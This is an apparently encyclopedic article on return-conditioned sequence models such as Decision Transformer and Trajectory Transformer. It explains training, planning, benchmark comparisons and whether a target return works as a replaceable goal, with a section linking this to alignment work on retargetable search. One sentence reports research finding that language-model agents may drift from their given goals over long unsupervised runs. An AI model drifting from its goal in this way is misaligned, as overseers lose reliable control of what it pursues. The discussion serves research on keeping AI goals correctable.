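# Return-conditioned sequence models: does a desired return or goal given as input work as a steerable goal?

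## Returns, planning and what it means for an agent to have a goal slot

A return-conditioned sequence model is a neural network that takes a desired score and a description of the current situation, and predicts the action that usually went with that score in recorded experience. The idea belongs to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that trains systems to act to collect reward. Chen, Lu and colleagues introduced the best-known example in *Decision Transformer* (2021). Janner, Li and Levine described a closely related model, the Trajectory Transformer, in *Offline Reinforcement Learning as One Big Sequence Modeling Problem* (2021).

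A return-conditioned sequence model often obtains a high return when given a high target return as input. It is less clear whether the target works as a goal or only as a label for one kind of recorded behaviour.

### A delivery robot

Suppose a robot carries parcels from a hospital's depot to an office on the far side. Its *state* at each minute consists of its position, its battery charge and whether it holds the parcel. The robot takes an *action*, such as driving forward or opening a door, and then receives a *reward* and enters a new state. The reward here is −1 for every minute that passes, plus a further 20 on arrival. A *trajectory* is the sequence of states, actions and rewards from one trip, and its *return* is the sum of those rewards. A trip through the long corridor takes eight minutes and has a return of 12. A trip through the courtyard takes five minutes and has a return of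 15, and one that wanders for eighteen minutes before arriving has a return of 2.

The *return-to-go* is the part of the sum that still lies ahead:

$$R_t = \sum_{t'=t}^{T} r_{t'}$$

Three minutes into the corridor trip, five minutes and the arrival bonus remain, so the return-to-go is 15. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) gives the more general form, which multiplies later rewards by powers of a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. The robot example sets γ to 1, which works when trips have a known maximum length.

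A *policy*, written $\pi(a \mid s)$, gives the probability of each action in each state. Say that hospital staff steered the robot by remote control for 100 trips. Sixty went through the corridor, thirty went through the courtyard, and ten entered the corridor and got lost. The average return is 11.9. This is the *value* of the depot under the staff's policy, which means the expected return from that state. The *Q-function* gives the expected return from taking a particular action in a state. It is 15 for entering the courtyard and about 10.6 for entering the corridor, because one in seven of the corridor trips got lost.

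That 10.6 describes what happens when the staff drive. It is not the best a robot could do after entering the corridor, which is 12. *Dynamic programming* finds the better figure by working with the values of the states that follow, and assuming the best action in each:

$$Q^*(s,a) = r(s,a) + \mathbb{E}_{s'}\left[\max_{a'} Q^*(s',a')\right]$$

If the robot must learn from the 100 recorded trips and may not make another, this is *offline reinforcement learning*, and the staff's driving is the *behaviour policy*. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) explains that this approach is appealing because new trials are expensive in robotics and dangerous in driving or medicine, while old records are often plentiful. But the learner cannot test its guesses, so if nobody tried the loading-dock door, it has no evidence about where the door leads.

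### Two designs

Levine and colleagues put the usual division of labour neatly. The reward function defines what an agent should do, and the learning algorithm determines how. In most trained policies this division is gone by the end of training, because the finished network simply maps states to actions. A *factored agent* keeps it. It has a world model, which predicts the next state from a state and an action. It has an objective, which scores predicted outcomes. And it has a search procedure that looks for the actions with the best score. At each step it solves something like

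$$\max_{a_0,\dots,a_d} \; \mathbb{E}\big[R(s_0,a_0) + R(s_1,a_1) + \dots + R(s_d,a_d) + \hat V(s_{d+1})\big]$$

where $s_0$ is the present state, the world model supplies the predicted states after it, $R$ is the objective and $\hat V$ is an estimate of everything beyond the planning horizon $d$. The agent takes the first action of the winning sequence, observes where it has ended up and plans again. Checking every possibility is hopeless for large problems (the cost that Murphy gives for full forward search grows exponentially in $d$), so practical planners sample candidate sequences and concentrate on the promising ones.

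*JEPA-TTT* (2026) puts the objective and the knowledge of the environment in separate components. Its planner works from camera images. A reward head, a small component that maps image features to a task score, is fitted before deployment and then frozen. When the physics of the environment changes, only the dynamics predictor keeps learning. In the cases shown, the old predictor gave a higher predicted return to the plan that did worse in reality, and the updated predictor ranked the plans correctly. This changes the knowledge and keeps the objective fixed, whereas a goal slot is of interest for replacing the objective while keeping the knowledge.

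This can fail even when a diagram shows the components as separate. Tamassia, De Smet and Marra (2026), in *Towards Zero-Shot Task Transfer with Neurosymbolic World Models*, observe that neural world models generally learn representations specific to their training task, which makes them hard to reuse for another. They propose making the reward prediction depend only on a structured, symbolic part of the model's state. The agent can then take on a new reward function without further interaction, provided that the same symbols can express it. The term $\hat V$ also has to be replaced, because it estimates how good states are for the old objective. If only $R$ is replaced, the agent will still partly pursue that objective.

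A return-conditioned model has no such boxes. One network approximates $\pi(a \mid s, g)$, where $g$ is a return. During training $g$ is the return that actually followed, and in use the operator fills in the return they would like, the *target return*. Asked for 15 at the depot, the hospital robot would head for the courtyard, because that is what preceded a 15 in the log. Nothing in this training calls for a map of the building or a comparison of routes, though the network may form either. (Trajectory Transformer sits between the designs, since it uses one network but searches among the trajectories that the network predicts.)

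*World Action Planner* (2026) compares planning with imitation across several tasks and notes that a planner learns the dynamics and the reward, then works out the best action at the time of use, whereas a policy must learn which actions to take during training. In a simplified linear setting, the performance gap between the planner and the best policy shrinks on every task roughly as $1/(\kappa\sqrt{K})$, where $K$ is the number of training episodes and $\kappa$ reflects how thoroughly exploration can cover the environment. The paper tests ordinary imitation, not return-conditioned models, but a return-conditioned model is also trained by imitation, with the outcome as an added input, and it too must learn its actions during training, for every setting of $g$.

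### A definition and five tests

A *goal slot* is an input or component that someone can set to change what an agent pursues without changing its knowledge or competence. Let $G$ be a set of permitted settings, where each $g$ in $G$ names an objective $u_g$, a way of scoring trajectories. The input is a goal slot over $G$ if, for every $g$ in $G$, the agent acts to score well on $u_g$ using the same knowledge and skills. An agent may therefore have a goal slot for a narrow range of goals but not for a wider one, and real systems will satisfy the definition to a degree.

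For a target return $g$, the natural reading is $u_g(\tau) = -|R(\tau) - g|$, so the closer the return is to $g$, the better. A target of 12 therefore means exactly 12, not 12 or more. If the courtyard were open, a robot whose goal slot worked perfectly in this sense would wait in the depot for three minutes before taking the courtyard, so that its return came to exactly 12.

The following five tests are this reference's working criteria, not an established standard.

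1. *Responsiveness.* Behaviour changes when the setting changes. One can start the robot twice from the same depot, with targets of 12 and 15, and compare the trips.
2. *Calibration.* The result matches the request: over many trips, the average achieved return equals the target. Many papers call this "alignment", a word with a broader meaning in AI safety.
3. *Reach.* The agent meets requests that lie beyond the recorded data. Suppose the loading dock does lead to the office, in three minutes. A return of 17 is then possible although the log stops at 15. The request has to be feasible, and a robot that fails to deliver 25 has failed no test.
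4. *Independence.* Changing the setting leaves knowledge and competence intact. The robot should know the building equally well whatever number it receives.
5. *Expressiveness.* The setting can state what the user wants. If the night staff want the robot to keep out of a ward where patients are asleep, no target return expresses that wish, unless the reward already counted it.

Passing the easiest of these tests doesn't show that a system would pass the rest. When someone turns a household thermostat from 18 to 21 degrees, the heating comes on, the room settles at 21, and the boiler works exactly as it did before. The dial is therefore responsive, calibrated and independent, but it isn't very expressive, because it can't be used to ask for drier air or a smaller bill. A text box is expressive, since a user can write any wish in it, but what they write may have no effect on the machine behind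 it.

Suppose the dial's numbers are misprinted, so that a setting of 21 always produces 17. The dial is miscalibrated, but the owner can still use it to set the temperature after learning to add four. A miscalibrated return input might be equally harmless if achieved return rises steadily with the target. A dial jammed at 20 is worse, because it controls nothing but looks calibrated as long as everyone in the house asks for 20.

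Independence is the hardest to see from outside. Suppose a heating dial switches between a strong boiler and a weak one without changing the thermostat's target. At the low setting the room stays at 15 degrees, as requested, because the weak boiler can't heat it any further. An observer who only reads thermometers will find this dial responsive and calibrated. Opening a window in January would reveal the difference, because a real thermostat would burn more fuel to hold the room at 15, while the weak boiler would let the temperature drop.

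The hospital log also shows why a graph of target against achieved return cannot settle whether the input is a goal slot, even if the line is straight. Given a target return of 2, a robot with a goal slot could wait in the depot for thirteen minutes and then take the courtyard. A robot that imitates logged trips with a return of 2 will get lost in the corridor, as happened on the ten trips in the log. Both take eighteen minutes, so both achieve the target. But if the courtyard closes and both robots can see that it has closed, the robot with a goal slot leaves three minutes earlier and takes the corridor, while the imitator gets lost as before.

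A factored agent can instead fail because its predictions are wrong. The unadapted planner in *JEPA-TTT* had a clear objective but chose badly because its predictions were out of date. Its results would not have matched the request, but fixing it would not require changing the objective.

### Why a replaceable goal would matter

If an agent has a goal slot, its owner can correct a wrong goal by entering a different one. For example, a hospital that finds its robot is waking patients can change the goal and keep everything the robot has learned about doors and corridors. Without a slot, the hospital has to retrain the robot, which may disturb abilities that nobody meant to change.

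In AI alignment research, *What's General-Purpose Search, And Why Might We Expect To See It* (johnswentworth, 2022) describes a larger version of this idea, a search process that takes a goal from a fairly broad class and returns a plan for it. Such a search is "retargetable". For example, a route-finding program that can plan a drive from Los Angeles to Seattle can plan one to Sacramento when given that destination instead. johnswentworth's earlier post, *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, proposes using this on advanced AI. Researchers would find the search process inside a trained network, find the network's own concept of, say, what the user intends, and make that concept the goal of the search. This would remove the problem of a system that has learned a different goal from the intended one. Researchers would still have to decide which goal to use, and the post concedes that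 aiming a superintelligence at a slightly wrong target would be a disaster.

The main dispute is whether an agent's competence is independent of its goal. In the comments on *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, one critic cites the chess program Stockfish as a case where it is not. Stockfish's search could in principle serve any goal, but its speed comes from specialised rules for judging whether a move helps to win. If its goal were instead to maximise the largest number of pawns it ever has, those rules and its table of solved endgames would be useless. johnswentworth replies that useful shortcuts tend to depend more on the environment than on the goal. For example, straight-line distance helps with planning road trips between almost any two towns. Both seem right about their own example, which suggests that the answer depends on how much of an agent's skill consists of stored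 conclusions about one objective.

There is little reason to expect a goal slot to appear by itself. *Can we change the goals of a toy RL agent*, a 2025 write-up of preliminary experiments, describes a search inside a small trained agent for goal-directed reasoning that could be redirected. The search found "goal-specific reflexes" instead, some of which could be partly redirected.

Return-conditioned models are attractive because their candidate goal slot is an input, so nobody has to search for it and an operator can set it by typing a number. Many current systems also take their goals as input, including language-model agents, which receive them as text. Arike, Donoway and colleagues warn in *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* that even a well-specified goal may shift gradually when an agent runs for a long time without supervision. It can be hard to say how far an agent's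 behaviour has moved from a text request, but with a target return, one can subtract the return achieved from the target.

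## How Decision Transformer is trained and asked for a return

Ten of the hospital's hundred recorded trips got lost in the corridor. They are useless for learning fast delivery, but each shows exactly how to get a return of 2. If the hospital labels those trips "2" and the courtyard trips "15", one network can learn from both without mixing them up. This method, called *hindsight relabelling*, treats each recorded outcome as if someone had asked for it and trains a network to respond with the recorded actions.

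### From relabelled goals to relabelled returns

Relabelling data with the outcome that was actually reached is an older idea than return-conditioned models. Ghosh, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Reach Goals via Iterated Supervised Learning*, trace it to a 1993 paper by Leslie Kaelbling and to hindsight experience replay, a 2017 method that made it popular in deep learning. Both relabelled destinations. For example, if a robot sets out for the pharmacy and ends up in the laundry, the record of its trip can be used as an example of how to get to the laundry. Both also used the relabelled data to estimate value functions.

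Ghosh and colleagues left out the value function. Their method, goal-conditioned supervised learning, takes two states $h$ steps apart in a trajectory and trains the policy to predict the action $a_t$ from the current state $s_t$, the later state $s_{t+h}$ as the goal, and the number of steps $h$. The agent then uses this policy to try for new goals, relabels the resulting trajectories in the same way and trains again. The policy is asked to be at the goal after $h$ steps, rather than as soon as possible, so a roundabout route of $h$ steps fully satisfies the request. For deterministic environments, Ghosh and colleagues proved that a policy that fits these examples closely everywhere also reaches goals nearly as often as any policy could, provided that the data cover every action.

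A model trained on relabelled records learns only what the recorded actions achieved. *Autonomous Learning From Success and Failure* (2025) identifies this as the method's central limitation. A robot that was sent to the pharmacy but ended up in the laundry learns a route to the laundry, but it doesn't learn that those turns were wrong for reaching the pharmacy.

Schmidhuber (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning Upside Down*, proposed a model that takes a desired return as input and outputs an action, the reverse of a Q-function, which takes an action and predicts a return. The input is a command of the form "get so much reward within so much time". The actions between any two moments of a recorded trial show how to fulfil one such command, so a single trial of 1,000 steps supplies about half a million training examples.

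Schmidhuber also suggested a switch that changes the command to "more than this much reward". With the switch on, a trip that returned 16 serves as an example of getting more than 8, 12 or 14. So a target return of 12 means "exactly 12" only because the usual labels record exact returns.

Srivastava, Shyam and colleagues (2019) turned the proposal into a working algorithm in *Training Agents Using Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning*. They illustrate the command with a toy world of four states. In the first state, action $a_1$ gives a reward of 2 and leads to a second state, where the only action gives a reward of −1. Action $a_2$ gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. An agent told to get a return of 1 in one step should choose $a_2$, but one told to get the same return in two steps should choose $a_1$ and then the action with reward −1.

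In larger problems, a neural network has to replace such a table. When Srivastava and colleagues simply appended the command to the description of the state, results were very inconsistent. They switched to networks in which the command multiplies internal signals, which makes the command hard to ignore. Appending the command can fail because training scores the network on predicting recorded actions. If the state alone is usually enough to predict them, the network can reach a low error without using the command.

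Srivastava and colleagues' agent gathered its own data. It began with random actions, kept its best episodes and then aimed for returns between the average return of those episodes and one standard deviation above it. The algorithm was competitive with established methods on three of four tasks and slower on the fourth. When the researchers withheld all reward until the end of each episode, it kept much of its performance, while the established methods became unstable, learned very slowly or did not learn at all.

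In *Reward-Conditioned Policies*, Kumar, Peng and Levine (2019) developed a very similar algorithm at the same time and compared two kinds of label, the return and the *advantage* of an action, which is how much more return followed the action than would be expected on average from that state. The advantage label did substantially better on all their benchmark tasks, but computing it requires a value function, which makes the method less simple. They also trained both versions offline, on a fixed dataset, where the return-conditioned policy did only about as well as *behaviour cloning*, which copies the recorded actions without using a label.

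### Decision Transformer step by step

Chen and colleagues kept the return label and the fixed dataset but added recent steps to the network's input. They wrote each recorded trajectory as one long sequence that lists, for each step, the return-to-go $R_t$, the state $s_t$ and the action $a_t$, in that order.

The network is a transformer, the architecture behind GPT-style language models. It reads a trajectory as a series of tokens, as a language model reads text, with one token for each of the three items in a step. A small learned layer for each type of item turns the raw numbers into a vector, and the model adds another vector that encodes the time step. The network reads the last $K$ steps, or $3K$ tokens, and a mask stops each position from using later tokens. At each state token, the network predicts the action.

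Training takes stretches of $K$ steps from the log and compares the predicted actions with the recorded ones. For continuous actions such as motor torques, the loss is the squared error:

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{t=1}^{K} \lVert a_t - \hat a_t \rVert^2$$

For discrete actions such as joystick moves, the loss is cross-entropy, the standard loss for choosing among categories. It has no other terms. Chen and colleagues also tried predicting states and returns, but saw no improvement. Training on actions alone never tests whether the model can predict where an action leads. It also doesn't test whether asking for a return produces that return, because the model does not act during training.

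Suppose the hospital robot has a second errand, to the pharmacy. As before, it receives a reward of −1 for each minute and a further 20 on arrival. One logged trip takes four minutes.

| Step | Return-to-go | State | Action | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | depot | drive forward | −1 |
| 2 | 17 | hall | turn left | −1 |
| 3 | 18 | passage | drive forward | −1 |
| 4 | 19 | pharmacy door | open door | 19 |

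The return-to-go rises during the trip because fewer minutes remain to be penalized. In another logged trip, the robot turns right in the hall, goes round by the laundry and takes six minutes. That trip's return is 14, and its return-to-go in the hall is 15. A network given only the state would have to split its prediction between left and right. If it is also given the return-to-go, it can learn to predict left in the hall when the value is 17 and right when it is 15.

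To use the trained model, the operator enters a target return and the current state, say 16 and the depot. The network predicts "drive forward", and the robot does this and receives a reward of −1. The program subtracts that reward from the target, giving 16 − (−1) = 17, and adds the new target and state to the sequence. The robot is now in the hall, and the network predicts "turn left". That step and the next also earn −1 each, so the target rises to 18 and then 19. The robot then opens the door and receives 19, which brings the target to 0.

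Subtracting each reward from the target does not check whether the new target is achievable. If a trolley blocks the hall and the robot loses a minute there, the target rises to 18, although the highest return possible from the hall is 17. No trip in the log has a remaining return of 18 in the hall. The network may well turn left anyway, since 18 is closer to 17 than to 15, but no training example shows which way to turn with that target. A planner would search for the best route from the robot's current position.

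When Chen and colleagues cut Decision Transformer's context to a single step, its score on the Atari game Breakout fell from 267.5 to 73.9 and its score on Pong fell from 106.1 to 2.5. They suggest that recent history allows the network to identify which of the many policies in the data produced the actions. If that is right, recent history helps select the behaviour along with the target return. For example, after a robot makes two wrong turns, its context resembles that of a trip that got lost, whatever target the operator has entered.

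The paper's own illustration is a search for the shortest path on a graph. The graph has 20 nodes, and the agent gets −1 for every step until it reaches a goal node. The training data are 1,000 random walks of ten steps each, with no expert among them. The operator does not know how long the shortest path is and so has no target to enter. Chen and colleagues therefore let the model choose. For this task they trained it to predict returns-to-go as well as actions, so that at each node it gives a probability for every path length $k$ that might remain. They multiply these probabilities by a preference for short paths:

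$$P(k) \propto P_{\text{model}}(k)\,(T + 1 - k)^{10}$$

With $T = 10$, this multiplies the model's estimated odds of a three-step path over a six-step path by about 110. A path length to which the model assigns zero probability stays at zero. The program draws a return from this distribution, and the model then predicts the action that goes with it.

The resulting paths were close to optimal. Most followed a stretch of an existing random walk, and 15.8% combined pieces of different walks into a path that no single walk contained. Unlike ordinary Decision Transformer, though, this procedure estimates which returns are possible from the current node and has a rule that prefers the better ones. The rule makes the agent look for short paths. Chen and colleagues used it only in this experiment, and in all the others a person chose the target return.

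### The 2021 results

Chen and colleagues mainly compared Decision Transformer with conservative Q-learning. This offline method learns a Q-function but deliberately keeps its estimates low, because a learner that picks the action with the highest estimate tends to pick actions it has overestimated. They conjecture that Decision Transformer does not need deliberately low estimates because it never maximises over a learned estimate.

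The first comparison used data from D4RL, a standard collection of offline datasets, for three simulated robots that learn to run or hop. Each robot has one dataset from a half-trained policy, one from the training history of such a policy, and one that mixes data from half-trained and expert policies. A score of 0 matches random actions and 100 matches an expert. Over the nine datasets, Decision Transformer averaged 74.7, conservative Q-learning 63.9 and plain behavior cloning 46.4.

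Later comparisons have not supported that lead. Chen and colleagues took the scores for conservative Q-learning from its original publication. Emmons, Eysenbach and colleagues (2021), in *RvS*, point out that those scores came from an older release of the data, which had faults that a later release fixed, and are no longer comparable. When they reran the method on the newer release, it averaged 80.6 on the same nine datasets. Bhargava, Chitnis and colleagues (2023), in *When should we prefer Decision Transformers for Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, ran both methods themselves and got 83.6 for conservative Q-learning and 77.5 for Decision Transformer.

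Decision Transformer's reported scores vary between papers. On the hopping-robot dataset that combines data from half-trained and expert controllers, Chen and colleagues report 107.6, while *In-Context Compositional Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports 57.5. *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (2026) says that the field's best-known papers report their results too differently for direct comparison. For example, it says Decision Transformer's results cover a comparatively restricted part of D4RL. A difference of a few points between two methods on these tasks is therefore weak evidence that one is better.

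The Atari experiment used 500,000 of the 50 million transitions recorded from an earlier agent's play, or 1%. A score of 100 matches a professional player's. The last two columns give results for clones that Chen and colleagues trained without a return input, one on all of the data and one on the best tenth.

| Game | Decision Transformer | Conservative Q-learning | Cloning everything | Cloning the top 10% |
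|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 267.5 | 211.1 | 138.9 | 28.5 |
| Qbert | 15.4 | 104.2 | 17.3 | 6.6 |
| Pong | 106.1 | 111.9 | 85.2 | 2.5 |
| Seaquest | 2.5 | 1.7 | 2.1 | 1.1 |

Decision Transformer performs about as well as conservative Q-learning overall, but much worse on Qbert. Its Breakout score is an average of three training runs whose results varied widely, with a spread of 97.5 points.

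Decision Transformer beat conservative Q-learning most clearly in Key-to-Door, a small grid world. The agent starts in a room with a key, passes through an empty room, and enters a room with a door, where it gets a reward only if it picked up the key. A method that passes value backwards one step at a time has to pass that reward's value through the whole middle phase. Return labels avoid this because every step of a successful episode has the label 1, including the step where the agent picked up the key. After training on 10,000 random walks, Decision Transformer succeeded in 94.6% of episodes and conservative Q-learning in 13.3%.

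### Against copying the best episodes

A much simpler way to use the same information is to discard all but the best episodes and clone those, with no return input. When Chen and colleagues tried this in Key-to-Door, the clone of the successful walks succeeded in 95.1% of episodes, so the return input added nothing there beyond discarding the failures.

The result was much the same on the control tasks. Cloning the top 10% averaged 56.7 over eight datasets, and the paper reports an average of 56.1 for Decision Transformer, though the eight scores it lists average 54.9. Chen and colleagues object that filtered cloning is not a realistic method, because finding the best percentage requires testing several in the environment. The objection is fair, but it also applies to their own method, since someone has to find a good target return.

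On Atari, the best tenth of the data is only 50,000 transitions, and behavior cloning on that tenth did far worse on Breakout and Pong than cloning all the data. Decision Transformer beat both methods on three of the four games. The model that cloned all the data used the same network and settings as Decision Transformer and lacked only the return input, so comparing the two shows the effect of that input. Adding it nearly doubled the score on Breakout.

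The hospital log shows why the two methods can give similar results when data are plentiful and different results when they are scarce. Asking a return-conditioned model for a return of 15 and cloning the best 30 trips both rely on the same 30 courtyard trips for the route. But only the return-conditioned model also trains on the other 70 trips, which contain examples of steering, braking and opening doors, and what it learns from them can carry over to the courtyard. With thousands of courtyard trips this would hardly matter, but with 30 it might determine whether the robot can get through a door.

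To test how much of this depends on the transformer, Emmons and colleagues replaced it with a plain network of two hidden layers that takes only the current state and the label as input. The label is either a return, expressed as the average reward over the remaining steps, or a goal, such as a position in a maze. They called the whole family of methods *reinforcement learning via supervised learning*, or RvS. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) follows them in treating filtering and conditioning as two forms of one approach. The table below gives their average scores. The running tasks include datasets from random policies, which lowers every score in that column. In AntMaze, a four-legged robot has to find its way through a maze, and in Kitchen, a robot arm has to complete several chores.

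| Method | Running and hopping | AntMaze | Kitchen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning everything | 39.6 | 16.7 | 51.5 |
| Filtered cloning | 56.2 | 41.4 | 36.7 |
| Decision Transformer | 57.0 | 19.8 | not run |
| Small network, return as label | 54.7 | 25.6 | 1.0 |
| Small network, goal as label | not run | 53.5 | 54.0 |

On the running tasks, three different methods finish within 2.3 points of each other, so neither the transformer nor the return label looks essential there. Chen and colleagues had found that a small network without history did worse than the transformer on Atari, and Emmons and colleagues stress that the size of theirs needed careful tuning. In the mazes, the choice of label matters more. A goal works about twice as well as a return with the same network, and Emmons and colleagues speculate that the spatial information in a goal helps the network to generalise. It also requires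 the user to know that the reward depends on reaching that place. In the kitchen, the return label made results worse, since the same data without any label gave 51.5.

Emmons and colleagues also varied the target on one dataset. They concluded that the network seemed to imitate a subset of the demonstrations, much as filtered cloning does, except that no one had to select the subset.

Bhargava and colleagues later made the best case for Decision Transformer. When they moved all the reward in the running tasks to the last step of each episode, Conservative Q-learning's score fell from 83.6 to 40.8, while Decision Transformer's fell only from 77.5 to 76.6. They recommended Decision Transformer for tasks with sparse rewards and for low-quality data. With all the reward at the end, the return-to-go is the same at every step because there is nothing to subtract until the episode is over. Decision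 Transformer did almost as well with this fixed label as with a running count, which suggests that the count contributes little on these tasks.

Omori, Dong and Ross (2025), in *Should We Ever Prefer Decision Transformer for Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, repeated the sparse-reward experiments and added filtered cloning with a small network, which the earlier comparison lacked. On the running tasks, filtered cloning used the top 10% of episodes. It averaged 78.2 against 75.4 for Decision Transformer and scored higher on seven of nine datasets. On two tasks with a simulated robot arm, it used only the successful episodes and succeeded in 89% of trials, against 86% for Decision Transformer. Its network had about half as many parameters as Decision Transformer and trained in about a third of the time.

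Omori and colleagues explain the result by imagining Decision Transformer without the return. If the current state contains everything relevant, this model does ordinary behavior cloning. When reward comes only at the end of an episode, adding the return back just identifies which episodes were good. Filtering out the other episodes provides the same information.

The margins are small compared with the variation between training runs, so it is safer to call the two methods equal than to say filtering is better. Omori and colleagues also trained Decision Transformer on the filtered data, and its average on the running tasks dropped from 75.4 to 72.9. Decision Transformer may therefore learn something useful from poor episodes, although on the robot arm it did slightly better with the filtered data. They tested only robotic tasks in which the network receives measurements such as joint positions,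 not Atari games, where filtering had done worst.

Anyone who only wants the highest score from a large dataset has little reason left to prefer the return input. But a filtered clone cannot change its behaviour on request. To get a return of 12 from the delivery robot, the hospital would have to select different trips and train a second clone, whereas a return-conditioned model takes 12 as an input. These benchmarks never use the input this way. Each reports the score at one target per task, and the experimenters choose that target to get a high score. Emmons and colleagues tuned the target for each task and settled on values between 40 and 110. For Qbert and Seaquest, Chen and colleagues asked for about five times the highest return in the data.

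## Trajectory Transformer: predicting whole trajectories and searching among them

Trajectory Transformer, which Janner and colleagues developed at about the same time as Decision Transformer, also applies a transformer to recorded trajectories. Decision Transformer needs a target return before it can act, but Trajectory Transformer can pursue a high return without one. Its network predicts which states, actions and rewards are likely to come next, and a search procedure compares the predicted trajectories and picks one.

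### One token per number

Decision Transformer turns a whole state into one token, whereas Trajectory Transformer gives every number its own. If a state has $N$ numbers and an action has $M$, each time step takes $N + M + 2$ tokens, with the last two for the reward and the return-to-go. Suppose the hospital robot's state consists of two position coordinates, its battery charge and whether it holds the parcel, and its action consists of a speed and a steering angle. One minute of a trip then becomes eight tokens:

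$$x,\; y,\; \text{charge},\; \text{parcel},\; \text{speed},\; \text{steering},\; \text{reward},\; \text{return-to-go}$$

Each value goes into one of 100 bins. The bins can have equal widths, so that each covers one percentage point of battery charge, or they can hold equal shares of the recorded values, so that there are more bins where the data are dense. On one dataset for a running robot, equal-width bins were too coarse to reproduce an expert's movements and gave a score of 40.8, while equal-share bins gave 95.0.

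Training raises the probability that the network assigns to each recorded token, given the tokens before it. With the return-to-go included, the quantity to maximise is

$$\sum_{t}\Big[\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log P(s_t^i \mid s_t^{<i}, \tau_{<t}) + \sum_{j=1}^{M}\log P(a_t^j \mid a_t^{<j}, s_t, \tau_{<t}) + \log P(r_t \mid s_t, a_t, \tau_{<t}) + \log P(R_t \mid r_t, s_t, a_t, \tau_{<t})\Big]$$

where $\tau_{<t}$ is everything before step $t$. The first term trains a world model, because it covers the states that follow earlier states and actions. The second trains a copy of the behaviour policy, and the other two train forecasts of the reward and the return-to-go. Decision Transformer's loss contains only the action term.

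Trajectory Transformer also places the return-to-go after the action, as a forecast of what that action will lead to. In Decision Transformer it comes before the action, so it can influence which action the network predicts.

### Beam search

To choose actions, Janner and colleagues borrowed *beam search*, a procedure that language models use to find probable sentences. It works as follows:

1. Start from the tokens for the current state and recent history.
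2. Extend this sequence with every possible next token, which gives one candidate per token.
3. Add up the log probabilities of each candidate's tokens, and keep the $B$ most probable candidates.
4. Extend each of those in the same way, and repeat until the candidates are long enough.

By default, the search keeps 256 candidates and plans 15 time steps ahead. The robot carries out the first action of the chosen sequence and then searches again.

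### Three uses and three places for the goal

Without any changes, this procedure imitates the recorded behaviour by finding a probable continuation of it, without using a goal. With data from expert policies, it matched or slightly exceeded the experts' returns on two locomotion tasks. With the hospital log, it would probably send the robot down the corridor, because most of the staff's trips went that way.

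The second use is reaching a chosen state. The network predicts each token only from earlier ones, so a goal at the end of the sequence could not affect the steps before it. Janner and colleagues therefore moved the final state to the front:

$$(s_T, s_1, s_2, \dots, s_{T-1})$$

This is hindsight relabelling with the final state as the label, so the goal is an input to the network, like the target return in Decision Transformer. Given that final state, beam search still looks for the most probable trajectory, which may not be the quickest.

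In the third use, seeking reward, the goal is in the rule that ranks candidates rather than in the network's input. The search still builds each time step from probable tokens, but it ranks sequences of time steps by their predicted rewards plus the predicted return-to-go at the end, and keeps those with the highest totals. This is the planning objective of a factored agent, with the return-to-go serving as $\hat V$, the estimate of reward beyond the planning horizon.

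Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, exclude Trajectory Transformer from the return-conditioned family because it plans inside a learned model. Trajectory Transformer also uses a value estimate, which sequence models are often said to do without. The network learns this estimate by predicting recorded returns, without dynamic programming, so the estimate is of the behaviour policy's value rather than the best policy's.

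The difference can change the robot's choice. Suppose the courtyard is closed, and the log also contains trips up a ramp that always take nine minutes, for a return of 11. Corridor trips average about 10.6 because some drivers got lost. If the search stops before the junction where they got lost, and the return-to-go forecast matches the average in the log, the robot takes the ramp. If the search extends past that junction, it can find a candidate that takes the correct turn and earns 12, so searching further ahead makes up for some of the drivers' mistakes. In mazes where the only reward comes at the goal, the forecast gave too little information to help, and Janner and colleagues replaced it with a Q-function from dynamic programming.

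A ranking rule can express more kinds of goals than a return input can. In principle, an operator could rank candidates by how close their total is to 12 instead of how high it is. The night staff could reject every candidate whose predicted coordinates fall inside the ward where patients are asleep. Neither change requires retraining. But as with any planner, a rule that rewards something new also needs a new $\hat V$.

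The candidates also depend on past behaviour. For each number in an action, the search considers only the 20 most probable of the 100 bins. Janner and colleagues regard this as an advantage, since a planner free to try any action tends to find actions for which the model's predictions are wrongly optimistic. But a good action may never become a candidate if the staff rarely took it.

### The 2021 results

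Janner and colleagues trained the network on recordings of a simulated humanoid and had it predict 100 steps ahead. The predicted movements looked the same as real ones. A standard world model, which predicts one step and feeds the result back in to predict the next, stayed accurate for only a few dozen steps even after tuning.

Long memory was not the main reason for Trajectory Transformer's accuracy. A version given only one previous step predicted about as well, except when the researchers hid half of each state's numbers at random. The test is also limited as evidence about planning, because all the recordings came from a single trained policy and the network predicted that policy's actions along with their results. Planning also requires predicting the results of actions that the policy seldom takes.

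On the nine locomotion datasets from the previous section, Trajectory Transformer averaged 78.9, about four points more than Decision Transformer. Janner and colleagues list 77.6 for conservative Q-learning, but later reruns of that method scored higher than both models. The result therefore shows only that planning with a sequence model was competitive in 2021. Planning was also slow, taking up to several seconds per action when the context was long.

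The goal-reaching test used a map of four connected rooms, where the agent travelled between rooms to the requested end points without any reward signal. In a follow-up with randomly generated maps, it reached 94% of the requested goals on maps it hadn't been trained on. Much of the training data came from an agent that could already reach goals, so the experiment shows that the goal input can direct an existing skill on a new map, but not that the model can learn the skill from poor data.

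### Generating the whole plan at once

In his thesis, *Deep Generative Models for Decision-Making and Control*, Janner (2023) concludes that accurate sequence models were still limited by the search algorithms used with them. His next step after the Trajectory Transformer was to make generating a trajectory and planning it nearly the same operation. To do this, Janner, Du and colleagues (2022) built Diffuser, described in *Planning with Diffusion for Flexible Behavior Synthesis*, using a diffusion model, the kind many image generators use.

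A *diffusion model* is trained to predict the noise that has been added to recorded examples. To generate an example, it starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time. Diffuser treats a trajectory as a grid, with one column for the state and action at each time step, and refines all the columns together. The first action can therefore depend on where the plan ends, which is awkward for a model that generates its plan from left to right.

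Diffuser learns a distribution $p(\tau)$ over trajectories without seeing any rewards. The goal comes in as a separate factor when the model generates a plan:

$$\tilde p(\tau) \propto p(\tau)\,h(\tau)$$

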